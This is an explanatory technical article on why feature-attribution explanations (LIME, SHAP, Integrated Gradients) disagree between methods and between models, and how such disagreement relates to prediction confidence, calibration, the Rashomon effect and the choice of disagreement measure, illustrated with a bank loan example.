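# Disagreement between local explanations and differences in prediction confidence

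## Labels, confidence and local explanations

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A local explanation accounts for one such decision, usually with a feature attribution, which is a list of numbers that measure how much each feature of the input contributed to the result. Attributions for the same input often differ. Two methods can disagree about one classifier, and one method can give different results for two classifiers that reach the same decision. It matters to anyone deciding how far to rely on an explanation whether these differences vary with the classifiers' confidence.

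Suppose a bank trains two classifiers on its past loans and runs one application through both. Model A rejects it with a probability of 0.95, and the attribution ranks a recent bankruptcy first. Model B also rejects it, with a probability of 0.60, but its attribution ranks a short employment history first and the bankruptcy near the bottom. The applicant is rejected either way but would draw quite different lessons from the two explanations. The difference in confidence might account for the difference in reasons. This could mean that explanations are less reliable when a model is unsure, or that two models' explanations differ more when their probabilities differ more. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the other.

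### From score to confidence

A record is one input to a classifier, such as a row of a table or a text. The classifier gives each record a score for each class, normally a probability. (Some tools explain the log-odds instead, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is about 2.94 for a probability of 0.95 and about 0.41 for 0.60.) A threshold turns the score into a label. With two classes the threshold is usually 0.5, and *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) kept it at that value in its comparison of 21 classifiers on tabular data. Both of the bank's models score rejection above 0.5, so both assign the label "reject".

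*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses "confidence" to mean the probability that a classifier gives to the label it predicts. The confidence gap is the absolute difference between two classifiers' confidences in the same label for the same record, here |0.95 − 0.60| = 0.35. The label must be the same because the difference alone does not show whether the models agree on the decision. If Model B had given rejection a probability of 0.40, it would have approved the loan with a confidence of 0.60, and the difference would still be 0.35.

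Low confidence and closeness to the threshold coincide when there are two classes and the threshold is 0.5, but they can differ otherwise. If a cautious bank rejects at any score above 0.3, a rejection at 0.90 is confident and one at 0.50 is not, though both are well above the threshold.

A classifier is calibrated when its scores match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the records that a calibrated two-class model scores at 0.8 belong to the positive class (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026, *CalArena*). Raw scores can be miscalibrated because a neural network that already classifies nearly all its training records correctly can still lower its training loss by raising its probabilities. Guo and colleagues give this explanation for the overconfidence they observed.

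How closely confidence scores match accuracy depends on the model. Guo and colleagues found that the average confidence of an old 5-layer image network closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had confidence well above its accuracy. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some later families of networks were both highly accurate and well calibrated. On tabular data, Manokhin and Grønhaug found that recalibration generally improved the probabilities of linear discriminant analysis but generally worsened those of CatBoost, a tree ensemble that was already among the best performers.

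If Model A is overconfident, its 0.95 might correspond to a true rejection rate of 0.80. Correcting this would shrink the gap between the models from 0.35 to 0.20, assuming Model B needs no correction, but Model A would still rank the bank's applicants in the same order. Part of any raw confidence gap between two different kinds of model may come from such miscalibration.

### How methods produce an attribution

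Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the main families of methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them rest on assumptions, for instance about what it means for a feature to be absent or which inputs count as neighbours of the record. These assumptions differ between the methods below.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which uses only the classifier's outputs. LIME generates many altered copies of the record (for a text, by deleting random words) and obtains the classifier's score for each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the scores, giving more weight to copies closer to the original and limiting how many features may appear. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues used the method from the start to compare competing classifiers on one document. One of their text classifiers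 separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers.

SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It starts from the base value, which is the average score expected before any of the record's features are known. It then reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the expected score. Because the credit can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. If Model A uses only two features and its base value for rejection is 0.30, learning the applicant's debts first might raise the expected score to 0.50, and learning of the bankruptcy might then raise it to 0.95. In the other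 order, the bankruptcy might raise it to 0.85 and the debts might add the last 0.10. The debts then get the average of 0.20 and 0.10, which is 0.15, and the bankruptcy gets the average of 0.45 and 0.55, which is 0.50. The two credits add up to 0.65, the score minus the base value.

Even two explanations that are both called SHAP can be calculated differently. A program can fill in a missing feature with values drawn from other applicants regardless of the known features, or only with values that are plausible given those features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only when the features are independent, which they rarely are in loan data. The base value, from which the attributions start, depends on the model as well as the method, so Models A and B can have different base values if their average scores on the same applicants differ.

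Gradient methods use the internals of a differentiable model, usually a neural network. The gradient measures how fast the score changes when a feature changes slightly, and the simplest attribution multiplies it by the feature's value. This goes wrong where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature's attribution is also zero, even though that feature alone raised the score from 0 to 1.

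Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, picks a neutral baseline input x′, such as a black image, and follows a straight line from it to the actual input x, accumulating gradients on the way:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, 20 to 300 evaluations of the network approximate the integral. The resulting attributions add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline, so the baseline's score corresponds to the base value in SHAP.

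Integrated Gradients and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues take a function that returns the smaller of two features, a baseline with both at 0, and an input with the first at 1 and the second at 3. The score rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from baseline to input, along which the first feature is always the smaller, so it credits that feature with the entire rise. SHAP averages over the orders in which the features can change from their baseline values to their input values. It gives each feature half the credit, because the score rises only when the last feature changes. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

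Explanation methods also produce values on different scales. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who work with explanations. Of these, 24 thought that values from different methods were not directly comparable, because LIME outputs the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP outputs shares of a score. They compared the top features, their order and their signs instead. The amount of disagreement found depends on which of these is used.

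### The Rashomon effect

Models A and B weigh the evidence very differently, even though they learned from the same past loans. A class of functions often contains many that describe the data differently but have about the same minimum error. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but give very different accounts of what happened.

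Breiman's example is a regression that may use any 5 of 30 variables, which allows about 140,000 combinations. He gives three possible equations whose errors lie within 1% of each other. Only one variable, x₈, appears in more than one equation, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in another. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, reports that the Rashomon effect has held up across a wide variety of datasets, and that computers can now list all the good models of some kinds, including sparse decision trees.

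The Rashomon set makes the idea exact. Choose a hypothesis class F, meaning the family of functions from which the models come (linear models, say, or tree ensembles), a loss L, a reference model f* (usually the best one found) and a tolerance ε. The set is then

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Nobody can compute the loss over the whole population, so *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025), a study of driving scenes, estimates it on validation data. The size of the Rashomon set depended on the kind of model. All 100 gradient-boosted tree models performed within 5% of the best model and so qualified, but only 32 of the 116 graph neural networks did.

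Membership in the Rashomon set limits only a model's average loss, so two members can give a particular record different labels. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* that two members can also agree on the label but assign it substantially different probabilities or base it on different features. The bank's two models agree on the label but differ in both of these ways. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) therefore compares models' explanations only where their predictions agree, a condition that membership in the Rashomon set does not impose.

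### What varies and what stays fixed

Researchers can find two different attributions for the same record through any of three comparisons, and readers can easily misread published results if they don't know which comparison the researchers made.

| Comparison | Varies | Fixed | Confidences involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two methods (method disagreement) | Explanation method | Model, record | One |
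| Two models (model disagreement) | Model | Method, record, predicted label | Two |
| Two runs (rerun noise) | Random sampling | Model, method, record | One |

One data scientist interviewed by Krishna and colleagues had encountered method disagreement in a loan case, where a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. The bank's situation is model disagreement, provided that the bank explains both models with the same method and settings. If it ran LIME on Model A and SHAP on Model B, nobody could tell whether the difference came from the models or the methods.

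Rerun noise arises because LIME draws its altered copies at random. SHAP often has to sample too, because there are too many feature orders to go through in full. Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline involves no random sampling. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME fairly robust to this noise because distant copies carry little weight, whereas *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The noise also affects the other comparisons. For example, if two runs of LIME on Model A produce different top features, a difference between Model A and Model B may only be rerun noise.

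### Confidence level and confidence gap

When two methods explain the same model, each record has only one confidence score, so the difference in confidence is always zero. That difference therefore cannot explain why the methods disagree about one applicant and agree about the next. If their disagreement is related to confidence at all, it must be related to the level of confidence. For example, LIME and SHAP might agree more often on applications that Model A rejects with 0.95 confidence than on those it rejects with 0.60. The same applies to two runs of one method.

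With two models, both the average confidence (the level) and the difference in confidence (the gap) can vary. The bank's models, at 0.95 and 0.60, have an average of 0.775 and a gap of 0.35. On another application they might give 0.79 and 0.76, which has the same average but a gap of only 0.03. On a third they might give 0.86 and 0.51, which has the same gap as the first but a lower average of 0.685. If attributions differ more at 0.95 and 0.60 than at 0.79 and 0.76, that suggests the disagreement depends on the gap, while a larger difference at 0.86 and 0.51 than at 0.95 and 0.60 suggests it depends on the level.

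In real data, the effects of two models' average confidence and of the gap between their confidences are hard to separate, because the average limits how large the gap can be. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, every confidence lies between 0.5 and 1. Two models that average 0.95 or 0.55 can differ by at most 0.10, while two that average 0.75 can differ by almost 0.50. Large gaps therefore occur only when the average is near the middle of the range. If disagreement rises when plotted against the gap alone, the rise may be an effect of the average.

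Averages can also mislead. Unsure models may produce erratic attributions, in which case Model B's confidence of 0.60 would fully explain the disagreement and Model A's 0.95 would be irrelevant. We could test this by adding a Model C that also rejects the application at 0.60, so that its confidence gap with Model B is zero. If the attributions for B and C still differ as much as those for A and B across many applications, there is little reason to think the gap causes the disagreement.

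## How disagreement between explanations is measured

Testing whether disagreement varies with prediction confidence requires a measure of how far apart two attributions are. Researchers use many such measures, and some rank the same pairs of attributions in opposite orders, so the choice of measure can determine the result.

Three small attributions are enough to show this. Suppose SHAP explains the rejection of a loan application by dividing the credit among a bankruptcy, the applicant's debts, a short employment history and a low income, in that order:

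A = (0.40, 0.10, 0.08, 0.02)

B = (0.20, 0.05, 0.04, 0.01)

C = (0.40, 0.08, 0.10, 0.02)

The letters here stand for attributions, not for the bank's models. B is half of A, and C is A with its second and third entries swapped. If the base value is 0.30 in each case, adding it to the attributions gives a score of 0.90 for A and C and 0.60 for B. The confidence gap is therefore 0.30 between the models behind A and B, and zero between those behind A and C.

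Comparing two attributions makes sense only if they describe the same quantity. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same output and use the same features. Attributions of a probability and of log-odds can differ greatly in size even when they explain the same decision of the same model.

### Agreement on the top features

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists and based six measures of disagreement on the answers. Of those interviewed, 21 called the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation and typically looked at the first five to ten. The sign of each contribution mattered to 19, the order of the top features to 18, and the relative order of particular features to 16. On all six measures, a lower value means more disagreement.

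Four of the measures compare only the k features with the largest attributions, ignoring sign when choosing them. If T₁ and T₂ are the top-k sets of two explanations, then

feature agreement = |T₁ ∩ T₂| / k

rank agreement = |{s in T₁ ∩ T₂ : rank₁(s) = rank₂(s)}| / k

sign agreement = |{s in T₁ ∩ T₂ : sign₁(s) = sign₂(s)}| / k

signed rank agreement = |{s in T₁ ∩ T₂ : rank₁(s) = rank₂(s) and sign₁(s) = sign₂(s)}| / k

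With k = 2, A and C share only the bankruptcy, which both put first, so all four measures equal 0.5. With k = 3, they share all their top features, so feature and sign agreement rise to 1, while the two rank measures fall to 1/3. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* that a systematic way of choosing k across models, tasks and datasets is hard to find. A k close to the total number of features also leaves little room for disagreement. Krishna and colleagues used k = 5 on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants with seven features. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6.

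Rank agreement is strict because it counts only features that have the same position in both explanations. If one explanation orders four features A, B, C, D and another orders them D, A, B, C, rank agreement is 0 at every k, even though A, B and C are in the same order in both.

### Agreement on the order

Krishna and colleagues' other two measures compare the order of a set F of n features, which the user can choose. One interviewee, for example, often checked whether salary mattered more than credit score in loan approvals. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, where dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks:

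Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of feature pairs that both explanations rank in the same order. With n features, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Explanations A and C differ on one of six pairs, so their pairwise rank agreement is 5/6, or 0.83. Their Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Kendall's τ, which many studies of text classifiers use, also counts pairs. It is the number of feature pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For A and C this gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Before using any of these coefficients, a researcher has to decide whether to rank features by signed or absolute attribution. A feature that counts strongly against the decision comes last in the signed ranking but may come first in the absolute one.

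Ties also need a rule, because they are common in sparse explanations. If LIME may use only 5 of 20 features, the other 15 all have an attribution of zero. If two such explanations choose entirely different features, ten features are at zero in both, and a program that breaks ties by column order will count all 45 pairs among them as agreeing. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, warn that a fixed tie-breaking order inflates similarity in this way, while random tie-breaking adds noise. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) uses a definition that counts a tied pair as neither agreement nor disagreement. Another version, τ_b, also corrects for the information lost through ties. Corsi and Urbano describe it as the version for cases where neither ranking is the reference, which includes comparisons of two models with similar accuracy.

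*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) also compares ranks, but distinguishes only the top k of N features. It keeps their ranks and gives every other feature the average of the remaining ranks, ℓ = (N + k + 1)/2. It then sums the absolute differences in rank, divides by the largest possible total, 2kℓ − k(k + 1), and subtracts the result from 1. For A and C with k = 2, the similarity is 1 − 3/8, or 0.63. Their feature agreement was 0.5, but this measure also gives credit for the bankruptcy's unchanged first place.

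### Distance, set overlap and top-weighted overlap

In a study of rerun noise, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use three other measures. Euclidean distance works directly on the attributions a and b:

Euclidean distance = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² )

Top-k Jaccard distance uses the same sets as feature agreement but divides by the number of features that appear in either set:

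Jaccard distance = 1 − |T₁ ∩ T₂| / |T₁ ∪ T₂|

With k = 3, the Jaccard distance between two sets of top-k features can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, for three, two, one or no shared features. Like feature agreement, it ignores order within the top set. *MCIR* (2026), which introduces another explanation method, therefore pairs it with a distance over the complete ranking, (1 − τ_b)/2, where τ_b is Kendall's rank correlation.

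Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, includes order and gives the most weight to the top. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed it for lists such as search results, which may be incomplete and share only some items. If o(ℓ) is the fraction of the first ℓ items that two lists have in common, then

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(ℓ−1) o(ℓ), summed over ℓ = 1, 2, 3, …

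Rank-biased overlap (RBO) has a persistence parameter p between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the top-ranked features. Two complete rankings of d features overlap fully from depth d onwards, so the terms beyond that depth add up to p^d. Hwang and colleagues set p = 1 − 1/d and report 1 − RBO as a distance.

With four features, p is 0.75 and the distance between A and C is 0.09. Swapping A's top two features instead would give a distance of 0.25, and swapping its bottom two would give 0.05. Spearman's correlation is 0.8 for all three swaps. Because p depends on d, distances from datasets with different numbers of features are not directly comparable. For example, swapping the top two features gives a distance of 0.25 with four features but 0.10 with ten.

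### Halving an attribution and reordering it

| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Top-2 Jaccard distance | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 − RBO | 0 | 0.09 |
| Feature agreement, k = 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 1 | 0.83 |
| Spearman's ρ | 1 | 0.8 |
| Kendall's τ | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pearson's r | 1 | 0.995 |

Of these measures, only Euclidean distance puts B further from A than C is. It depends on the size of the attributions, and in SHAP their sum is tied to the score, so it responds to a difference in confidence even when two models weigh the features in the same proportions. The rank measures change only if the order of the features changes, and confidence can change without affecting that order. For the same models and records, a plot of disagreement against the confidence gap could therefore show a clear relation with Euclidean distance and none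 with Spearman's correlation. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations across equally good models and also found that the choice of measure matters.

Dividing each attribution by the sum of its absolute values removes the effect of scale. A and B then become identical, and the distance between A and C becomes 0.05. But it also hides the fact that B's model found only half as much evidence for rejection as A's, which an applicant might want to know.

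*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) rescales differently, dividing the change in each feature's attribution by its original value to compare explanation methods whose outputs differ in size. Halving still affects the result. Every entry falls by 50% from A to B, so the Euclidean length of the four relative changes is 1, compared with 0.32 from A to C. The result also depends on the starting point, because every entry rises by 100% from B to A. It grows without limit as an original attribution approaches zero.

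One of their measures, Relative Output Stability, then divides the relative change by the change in the model's logit, which is the log-odds when there are two classes. They designed it for one model and slightly altered copies of a record, and it would work poorly for adjusting two models' disagreement for their confidence gap. A and C have the same score, so the divisor would be the small constant the researcher chose to avoid dividing by zero, and the swap of two minor features could appear enormous. Dividing by the gap also assumes that disagreement grows in proportion to it, which is part of what needs testing.

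### Rank correlation or Pearson's correlation

Pearson's correlation is computed from the attributions themselves, using their deviations from the averages ā and b̄:

Pearson's r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √( Σ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σ (bᵢ − b̄)² )

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) argue in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* that Pearson's r is better than rank correlation for comparing explanations. In their toy example, two methods explain why a classifier considers the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great" positive. One gives the first six words attributions that rise from 0.01 to 0.06, and gives "great" 1.00. The other gives the same six words attributions that fall from 0.06 to 0.01, and gives "great" 0.80. A reader would say that these explanations agree, and Pearson's r is 0.99. But Kendall's τ is (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43, because only six of the 21 pairs of words, those that include "great",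 are in the same order in both explanations.

Neely and colleagues show a similar case with real explanations. Several methods highlight roughly the same words in a sentence from a film review, but the average τ between the methods is only 0.01. Most words in a text contribute almost nothing, and because τ gives every pair of words equal weight, small differences among these words can determine its value.

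Jukić and colleagues also point out that Pearson's r was consistently higher than τ in their experiments, but this is weaker evidence because the two coefficients have different scales. When two variables follow a joint normal distribution, τ equals (2/π) arcsin r, so an r of 0.60 corresponds to a τ of only 0.41. Attributions are not normally distributed, but the coefficients should still differ somewhat even without noise among the minor words. Neely and colleagues reported similar results with Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations.

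Pearson's r also misses some differences. One dominant feature can bring it close to 1 even when the other attributions differ, as it does for A and C. An applicant who can't undo a bankruptcy may care most about whether debts or employment comes second, but an r of 0.995 would give little sign that their order had changed. Adding the same amount to every attribution also leaves r unchanged. Subtracting 0.10 from each entry of A gives (0.30, 0, −0.02, −0.08), which has a correlation of exactly 1 with A even though two of the features now count against rejection.

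Hwang and colleagues chose measures based on ranks and top sets because practitioners read explanations as ranked lists, and because a small Euclidean distance can hide a change in the leading features. This is a good reason to measure the top of the list, but not to give the bottom equal weight. In the Rashomon example, feature agreement is 1 with k = 1, which fits the impression that the explanations agree. For a long text, a top-k measure or RBO matches how people read explanations better than Kendall's τ over every word.

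### Baselines for judging the amount of disagreement

With p = 6/7, the RBO between the two explanations in the Rashomon example is 0.76, only 0.10 above the average for two random orderings of seven features (0.66). Chance levels also differ between measures. For random rankings of the seven COMPAS features with k = 5, feature agreement averages 5/7 (0.71) and rank agreement averages 1/7 (0.14). If a study finds higher feature agreement than rank agreement, the difference may therefore be due to chance levels rather than the explanations.

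Random rankings provide a lenient baseline, though. Two runs of SHAP on the same model will usually be much closer than two shuffled lists, even when they differ enough to mislead someone. Hwang and colleagues wanted a baseline with a more realistic amount of variation, so they used the Mallows model, which generates rankings by disturbing a central one, π₀. The probability of a ranking π is

P(π) = q^D(π, π₀) / Z

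where D is the number of pairs that π and π₀ put in opposite orders, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At q = 0 every ranking equals the central one, and as q approaches 1 all orders become equally likely. With four features and q = 0.4, the central order has a probability of 28%, and each order that differs from it by one swap of neighbours has a probability of 11%. The researchers draw two rankings around the same centre, calculate their Jaccard distance or 1 − RBO, and average the result over 20,000 such pairs.

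For four features and q = 0.4, the average top-2 Jaccard distance is 0.43, compared with 0.61 for random orders. The distance between A and C is 0.67, which is higher than both. Swapping two minor features therefore looks worse than chance by this measure, even though the Spearman correlation of 0.8 is far better than the chance average of 0. With so few features, a top-2 set is too coarse to support a conclusion from one record.

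Euclidean distance needs a baseline with magnitudes, and for this the researchers use a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a fixed total at random. A total T goes to d features, of which r dominant ones receive a share ρ on average. A concentration parameter κ controls how closely each draw keeps to the average shares. For two independent draws X and Y,

expected squared distance = (2T² / (κ + 1)) × (1 − ρ²/r − (1 − ρ)²/(d − r))

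and its square root is the reference value. With A's total of 0.60, one dominant feature, ρ = 0.7 and κ = 10, this is 0.18. The distance of 0.21 between A and B is slightly above it, and the 0.03 between A and C is far below.

Hwang and colleagues vary the parameters (q from 0.3 to 0.5, ρ from 0.6 to 0.8, κ from 5 to 15) and count how often observed distances exceed the lowest reference value. They stress that the ranges are not confidence intervals and that exceeding them does not establish statistical significance. They chose the central parameter values to roughly match the scale of variation or of SHAP values in their own data, so the share of comparisons above the baseline depends partly on that choice.

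The Dirichlet baseline is also limited when the explanations come from different models. Its two draws have the same total, which is reasonable for reruns of SHAP on one model because the score stays the same. When the totals differ, as with A (0.60) and B (0.30), a distance above the baseline may reflect only the difference between the models' scores.

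## What a difference in confidence does to an attribution

When two models give a record different scores, their SHAP attributions usually have to differ too. Simple arithmetic gives the smallest possible difference.

### The smallest possible distance

SHAP values add up to the score minus the base value, a property that Lundberg and Lee call "local accuracy". For a model f with base value b and SHAP values φᵢ,

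Σ φᵢ = f(x) − b

The next steps are our own derivation from this rule. Write the equation once for each of two models and subtract. If dᵢ is the difference between the two SHAP values of feature i, the differences add up to

D = Σ dᵢ = (f₁(x) − f₂(x)) − (b₁ − b₂)

The Euclidean distance is smallest when D is spread evenly, so that each of the n features differs by D/n. Any other division makes the distance larger (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

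Euclidean distance ≥ |D| / √n

Suppose the bank's two models use ten features and have the same base value. They reject the application at 0.95 and 0.60, so D is 0.35 and the distance is at least 0.35/√10, or about 0.11. If the attributions differ only for the bankruptcy, the distance is 0.35. With 100 features, the minimum distance would be 0.035, although the absolute differences would still add up to at least 0.35.

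D, the difference between the two models' SHAP totals, equals the difference in their scores only if their base values match. When the scores are probabilities, the base values will roughly match if both models are calibrated and SHAP averages their scores over the same representative applicants, because each average is then close to the actual rejection rate. If Model A's base value were 0.45 and Model B's were 0.10, D would be zero and the attributions could be identical despite the 0.35 gap between the scores. If two models both score 0.80 but have base values of 0.30 and 0.20, they have no confidence gap, yet their SHAP totals must differ by 0.10.

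Two attributions must be some distance apart when D is large, but they can also differ when D is zero. Suppose two models score an application at 0.90 from a base value of 0.30. The first model's attribution could be 0.50 for the bankruptcy and 0.10 for the debts, and the second model's could be the reverse. Both attributions add up to 0.60, but the distance between them is 0.57.

Even a single model can have different attributions with the same total. Sarpong and Commey apply Integrated Gradients to the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Each feature gets half the credit with a baseline of (0, 0), but the second feature gets all of it with a baseline of (1, 0). The function is 0 at both baselines and 1 at the input, so both attributions add up to 1.

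Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found a similar effect in simulated credit data. They explained a declined applicant's score by comparing it with those of two groups of applicants who had passed, keeping the model and the applicant's record the same. A recent serious delinquency accounted for the largest part of the difference when the group was a broad sample of applicants who had only just passed. Revolving credit accounted for the largest part when the group's delinquency histories were more similar to the declined applicant's.

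Rank measures have no such minimum, as the halved attribution in the earlier example showed. Recalibration can scale an attribution in the same way. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides all of a model's log-odds by the same constant. With a constant of 2, a confidence of 0.95 falls to 0.81. If SHAP explains the log-odds, every attribution halves and the order of the features stays the same.

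### Methods with and without the sum property

The same minimum applies to any method whose attributions add up to the score minus a reference score. Sarpong and Commey list Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation among these methods. The last two pass a neural network's output back through its layers to the input. In layer-wise relevance propagation, the total at every layer equals the full score, so the reference score is zero and D is the difference between the two scores.

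For Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, which is possible for most deep networks. The attributions then add up to almost the entire score. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that if a researcher averages over many random baselines instead, the attributions add up to the score minus the mean score of those baselines.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that this property gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it most desirable where people use the score as a number, such as to set an insurance premium, rather than only to pick a label. But the property doesn't determine how a method divides the total among the features. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives the example of Saabas values, an older attribution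 method for decision trees. They have the same total as SHAP values but can divide it differently because they don't average over all orders of the features.

LIME generally lacks the sum property, although it is closely related to a version of SHAP. Kernel SHAP also fits a linear model to the scores of altered copies of the record. It gives infinite weight to two of them, the copy with every feature present and the copy with every feature absent, which forces the fitted model to match both the score and the base value. LIME gives all its copies finite weights and also penalises complexity, so its linear model can miss the score of the record it explains. Lundberg and Lee conclude that LIME's choices violate local accuracy, consistency or both. (Consistency means that a feature's attribution should not fall when a model comes to rely on it more.)

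LIME's coefficients can be the same for two models that differ in confidence. If Model A's score exceeds Model B's by exactly 0.35 for every altered copy of the input, LIME can give the two models the same coefficients and different intercepts. SHAP could give them identical attributions only if their base values also differed by 0.35.

Attributions that measure the effect of removing one feature at a time can add up to less or more than the total effect. Sudjianto and Burakov study such a measure, the change in the log-odds of default when a lender learns one characteristic after all the others. If a record contains the same delinquency indicator twice, removing either copy changes nothing, so both receive zero even though the delinquency matters. If two characteristics are informative only in combination, each receives the full effect, so the sum is twice the total.

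The sum property also provides a simple check on a comparison, because the base value plus the SHAP values should equal the model's output. Hwang and colleagues found that repeated runs with different background samples reproduced the same output almost exactly. For one type of neural network, however, outputs reconstructed from separate batches of runs differed by as much as 0.22 on one dataset, so they did not attribute the distances between those explanations to the background data alone.

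### Saturated probabilities

Gradients respond to confidence differently. Many classifiers first calculate the log-odds z and then convert them to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability is

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) × ∂z/∂xᵢ

The formula is standard calculus, and the examples that follow are our own. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.0099 at 0.99, so a small change in a feature moves the probability about a twenty-fifth as much at 0.99 as at 0.5. This effect is called saturation, and Sundararajan and colleagues criticised gradients using the extreme case, a flat function whose gradient is exactly zero.

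A more confident model can have smaller gradients but larger SHAP values. Suppose Model A predicts a probability of 0.95 and Model B predicts 0.60. If they have the same log-odds gradients, A's probability gradients are a fifth of B's. But if both models have a base value of 0.30, A's SHAP values add up to 0.65 and B's to 0.30.

The effect of a confidence gap on gradients also depends on where the gap falls. The factor changes by only 0.01 between 0.50 and 0.60, but by 0.088 between 0.89 and 0.99. A study that measured distances between probability gradients could find a much stronger effect of the same gap at high confidence than near 0.5, even if the models' log-odds gradients were identical.

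With two classes, saturation changes the size of the gradients but not their order, because it scales every feature's gradient by the same factor. For logistic regression, Integrated Gradients with the same baseline also ranks the features identically for the probability and the log-odds, because the log-odds gradients are constant along the path. In a neural network, the log-odds gradients can change along the path. Integrated Gradients for the probability gives more weight to the gradients where the probability curve is steep, so its ranking can differ from the ranking for the log-odds.

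Several classes complicate even the simple gradient. The softmax function converts a separate score z_k for each class into probabilities, p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ e^(z_k). The gradient for class c is then

∂p_c/∂xᵢ = p_c × Σ p_k (∂z_c/∂xᵢ − ∂z_k/∂xᵢ), summed over every other class k

What matters is how much a feature raises the class's score compared with the scores of its rivals, and each rival counts in proportion to its probability. Suppose a bank's model can reject an application, refer it to a person or approve it, and these are the gradients of the three class scores:

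| Feature | Reject | Refer | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Debts | 1 | −1 | 0 |

If the probabilities are 0.6 for rejection, 0.3 for referral and 0.1 for approval, the gradient of the rejection probability is 0.12 for the bankruptcy and 0.42 for the debts. The debts rank first because the bankruptcy raises the score for referral as much as the score for rejection. Swapping the probabilities of referral and approval leaves confidence in the rejection at 0.6 but changes the gradients to 0.36 for the bankruptcy and 0.30 for the debts, so the bankruptcy ranks first. With more than two classes, two models can therefore rank the features differently even if they have the same confidence and the same gradients of their class scores.

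### SHAP on the probability and log-odds scales

SHAP rankings can differ between probabilities and log-odds even with two classes. SHAP averages the model's output over the features that are still unknown, and averaging log-odds gives a different result from averaging probabilities. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of two equally likely log-odds, 0 and 4, which average 2. The corresponding probabilities, 0.50 and 0.98, average 0.74, which converts to log-odds of only 1.05. SHAP takes averages like these each time it reveals a feature, so changing the scale can affect some features more than others.

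*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) derives SHAP values for a logistic model with two independent, normally distributed features. On the log-odds scale, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. On the probability scale, the SHAP value also depends on the other feature and on how widely both features vary.

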